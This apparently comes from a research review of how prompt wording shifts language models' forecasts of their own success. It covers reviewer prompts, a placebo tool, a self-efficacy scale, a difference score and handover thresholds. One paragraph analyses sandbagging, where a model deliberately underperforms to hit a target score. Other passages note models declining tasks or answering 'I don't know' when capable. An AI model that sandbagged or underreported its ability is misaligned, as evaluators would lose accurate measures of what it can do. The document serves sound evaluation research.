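Kaddour and colleagues have the cleanest comparison. They had the reviewing model judge each finished patch again, with a prompt that told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The new wording couldn't change whether the patch worked, so it could affect only the report.

| Model | Drop in estimate, working patches | Drop in estimate, failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
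|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by the same amount whether or not the patch worked. It became less overconfident, but only in the way that any overconfident forecaster does after subtracting 12 points from everything. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more on failed patches, which suggests that they found real faults. (With 100 tasks, the difference between failed and working patches could still be chance, with p-values of 0.18 and 0.09.)

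Reviewers told to look for bugs also did more work, averaging 23.4 steps per review instead of 12.7. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an estimate of 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further through the program, noticed that a later step would drop it again, and gave 25%. The instruction therefore changed the model's effort as well as its report. Merely calling the model a poor reviewer might lower its estimates without prompting any of this extra checking.

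#### A tool that only sounds helpful

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether a report changes when the wording changes but the task stays the same. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error. With each action, the model rated how aversive its state was from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state to baseline" and was recommended for moments of strain, but it only returned a message.

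Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after a model used the tool, although none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect, ranging from no change for Claude to −0.57 for Grok. This suggests that the drop was not just a result of models using the tool when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The tool's description mattered more than the message it returned. When the prompt told models to ignore such language and report only on the task, Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after using the tool, while Claude stopped using it.

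Szeider points out two possible explanations. Either nothing changed inside the model and the rating simply followed the description, or the description did change something and the rating accurately reflected that change, much as a placebo can reduce pain. In both cases, the rating is poor evidence about progress on the task.

The experiment measured aversiveness rather than competence, and a person could reasonably feel better after a break without being any closer to finishing. Szeider proposes running the same test on confidence, with a tool that claims to boost it but does nothing. That test would be more informative, because a forecast of success should depend on the chance of success.

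#### A questionnaire with stable answers

A model's reports about its competence can also be stable without measuring that competence. In *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a questionnaire designed for people, who rate ten statements from 1 to 4. Across three runs, 95% of the ratings were identical. Grok 4 scored 31 out of 40 in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18, yet Grok was among the worst at summarising texts.

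The models' written explanations suggest that the scores partly reflect how willing a model is to describe itself in human terms. Models with high scores did so and wrote assertively, while those with low scores rejected words such as "effort" and "coping" as not applicable to software. Qwen3-30B rejected them most consistently and got the lowest possible score, 10. After answering three mathematics questions without feedback, it scored 30. The lowest-rated statement was about getting what one wants despite opposition, which a well-behaved assistant might reject however capable it is.

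Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect reasoning style. Their evidence against a link with ability is weaker than their evidence for style, because they used only three questions per task and every model answered all the mathematics and common-sense questions correctly, which left no differences on those tasks for the scores to predict. They didn't test a capability frame, but the scores did fall under mild pressure. When the researchers kept asking Gemma 3 27B whether it was sure, its score after the summaries dropped from 21 to 10.

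### Comparing the two shifts

A report that moves with a frame isn't necessarily wrong. The frame may have changed the model's behaviour too, and then an accurate report ought to move. To tell these apart, a researcher can measure both changes and subtract:

D = (R_high − R_low) − (S_high − S_low).

For each frame, R is the average forecast and S is the actual success rate. D can be rearranged as (R_high − S_high) − (R_low − S_low), which is the overconfidence under the high frame minus the overconfidence under the low frame. Xu and colleagues calculated a score of the same form for their personas, with the unframed model in place of the low frame.

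The numbers in the next table are invented. The forecasts are the same in every row, and only the success rates differ.

| Invented result | Forecast, high frame | Forecast, low frame | Success, high frame | Success, low frame | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 30 |
| B | 80% | 50% | 70% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 50% | 65% | 55% | 20 |

In A, the model solves 60% of the problems whichever sentence comes first, so the 30-point difference between its forecasts comes from the frame and contains no information about its ability. The forecast under the low frame is closer to the actual success rate, but that doesn't make low frames a good way to get honest answers, because most models are overconfident and almost anything that lowers their forecasts will bring the average closer to the success rate.

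In B, the forecasts fell by exactly as much as the success rate, and the model is overconfident by 10 points under both frames. Its forecasts are fairly accurate, but its performance depends on the frame. Someone who tested it only with the low frame would see a success rate of 40% and a forecast of 50%, and might reasonably conclude that the model is weak and that its self-assessment is roughly right. But it can solve 70% of the same problems under the high frame, and the tester is less likely to notice the mistake because the forecast is close to the result.

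Something like B could happen with the models that Wu and colleagues trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable. Those models chose "I don't know" on some questions they could have answered. If they had forecast a lower score, they would have been right, but the score would still have understated what they knew. Similarly, an agent that stops early because it expects to run out of room could be right that it will fail, even if it could have finished.

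C is a mixture. Of the 30 points by which the forecasts moved, 10 match a real change in performance and 20 do not.

#### When a report changes the result

If a model may decline tasks, a frame that lowers its forecasts can also lower its measured success rate, even when it has no effect on how well the model works. Suppose a model told it is incapable forecasts a 30% success rate but would solve 60% of the problems if it tried them all. If the low forecast leads it to decline a third of them, regardless of which it could solve, its success rate over all the problems falls to 40%, and the gap between forecast and performance shrinks from 30 points to 10. The contract experiment gives some reason to expect this, since the models there declined the tasks they rated low. A researcher should therefore run the test once with declining allowed and once with every task compulsory.

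D can also be zero by coincidence, because a frame might lower the forecasts and the success rate by similar amounts for unrelated reasons. To check, the researcher can collect forecasts in a separate session, include the frame only there, and explain in the prompt that another copy of the model will do the work without it. Forecasts that track performance should then return to their no-frame level. If they stay low, the wording is driving them, even though D was zero when both sessions included the frame.

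#### How many attempts the test needs

Most of the noise comes from the success rates. With a success rate near 50% and n independent attempts under each frame, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). That is 7 points for 100 attempts, so a study of that size could easily miss a 10-point drop and report that performance stayed the same. Detecting a D of 10 points about 80% of the time would take roughly 390 attempts under each frame, even if the forecasts had no noise. Running the same tasks under both frames would reduce that number. A claim that a persona changed confidence "but not accuracy" should come with the range of accuracy changes the data can rule out.

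### Is a correlation good enough?

Framing effects sometimes matter little if a model's forecasts still tend to be higher on the tasks it passes. For example, if a developer always uses the same prompt and only needs to know which ten patches to inspect first, a uniform shift in the forecasts makes no difference, because the order stays the same.

Framing that shifts a model's forecast of its own success matters when the forecast has to clear a threshold. In an invented example, an agent keeps any task it gives at least an 80% chance of success and hands the rest to a person. Telling the agent it is capable adds 10 percentage points to every forecast but has no effect on the work, so the agent now keeps tasks it would otherwise have rated between 70% and 80% and handed over.

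| Number of tasks | Forecast, no frame | Forecast, high frame | Tasks the agent would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85% | 95% | 32 |
| 30 | 70% | 80% | 15 |
| 30 | 50% | 60% | 6 |

The AUROC is 0.77 in both columns. The agent keeps 40 tasks and fails 8 of them without the frame, and keeps 70 and fails 23 with it. Its failure rate on the tasks it keeps therefore rises from 20% to 33%, and a researcher who looked only at the correlation between forecasts and results would miss the increase.

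Real differences in wording can have this effect on a smaller scale. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 99 trivia questions and give their confidence. The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The researchers then asked about the same fixed answers in equivalent ways, such as asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from one. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold compared with an earlier rating. Each model gave fewer than ten wrong answers, so the AUROCs could be some way off. Counting the crossings doesn't require knowing which answers were correct, but each percentage represents only four to nine questions.

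A correlation between ratings and performance across tasks is also weak evidence of how performance on a given task changes when a prefix changes its rating. In the motivation study, for example, models did better on the tasks they rated as more motivating, but that correlation could hold even if a prefix raised a task's rating without changing performance on it.

### Evaluations and handing over tasks

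An evaluation of what a model can do shouldn't treat a modest self-report as support for a low score, because the same framing may have caused both. It is safer to run the tasks under several frames, including a neutral one of the same length, and to require an attempt each time. If one frame gives a higher score and does so again on fresh tasks, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the score on the fresh tasks is the better estimate of ability.

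A model's forecasts of its own performance also affect whether it could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in an evaluation. Barkan and colleagues note that a model aiming for a particular score needs to know which questions it can solve. A model that expects to pass 80 of 100 tasks and wants to score 40 would spoil half of its answers. If it can really pass only 50, it would score about 25, which may be low enough to attract attention. A frame that raised the model's forecasts without improving its work would make it miss its target by more.

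Raw forecasts from different models can't be compared directly to decide when to hand over a task. On one of the tasks in Suvarna and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A system that let the small model keep any task it rated above 80% would have left this one with Qwen3.5-9B. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the small models' estimates are too unreliable for deciding how much computation to spend on a task.

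A developer with records of past tasks can correct the overconfidence by fitting a curve that converts the model's estimates into observed success rates. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2 Codex's ordinary reviews. The average gap between estimate and success rate, measured within groups of similar estimates, fell from 42 points to 1. Prompting the model to look for bugs had reduced the gap only to 30.

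Such a curve is only a partial solution, because it cannot make the estimates better at separating correct patches from incorrect ones. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would mostly be close to the average of 35%. They would be well calibrated but nearly useless for choosing which patches a person should check. The bug-finding prompt may be worth its price for that purpose with Gemini and Claude, at $0.52 per review instead of $0.23, although the evidence that it helps them is still weak.

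The curve also applies only to the prompt under which it was measured. If someone later adds "you are a world-class engineer" to the system prompt, the old correction may be wrong by however much that sentence shifts the forecasts, and nobody could tell from the forecasts alone. The developer would have to collect new results under the new prompt, including some from tasks that the agent would have handed over. When a program can test the finished work, the test result is better evidence than either forecast.
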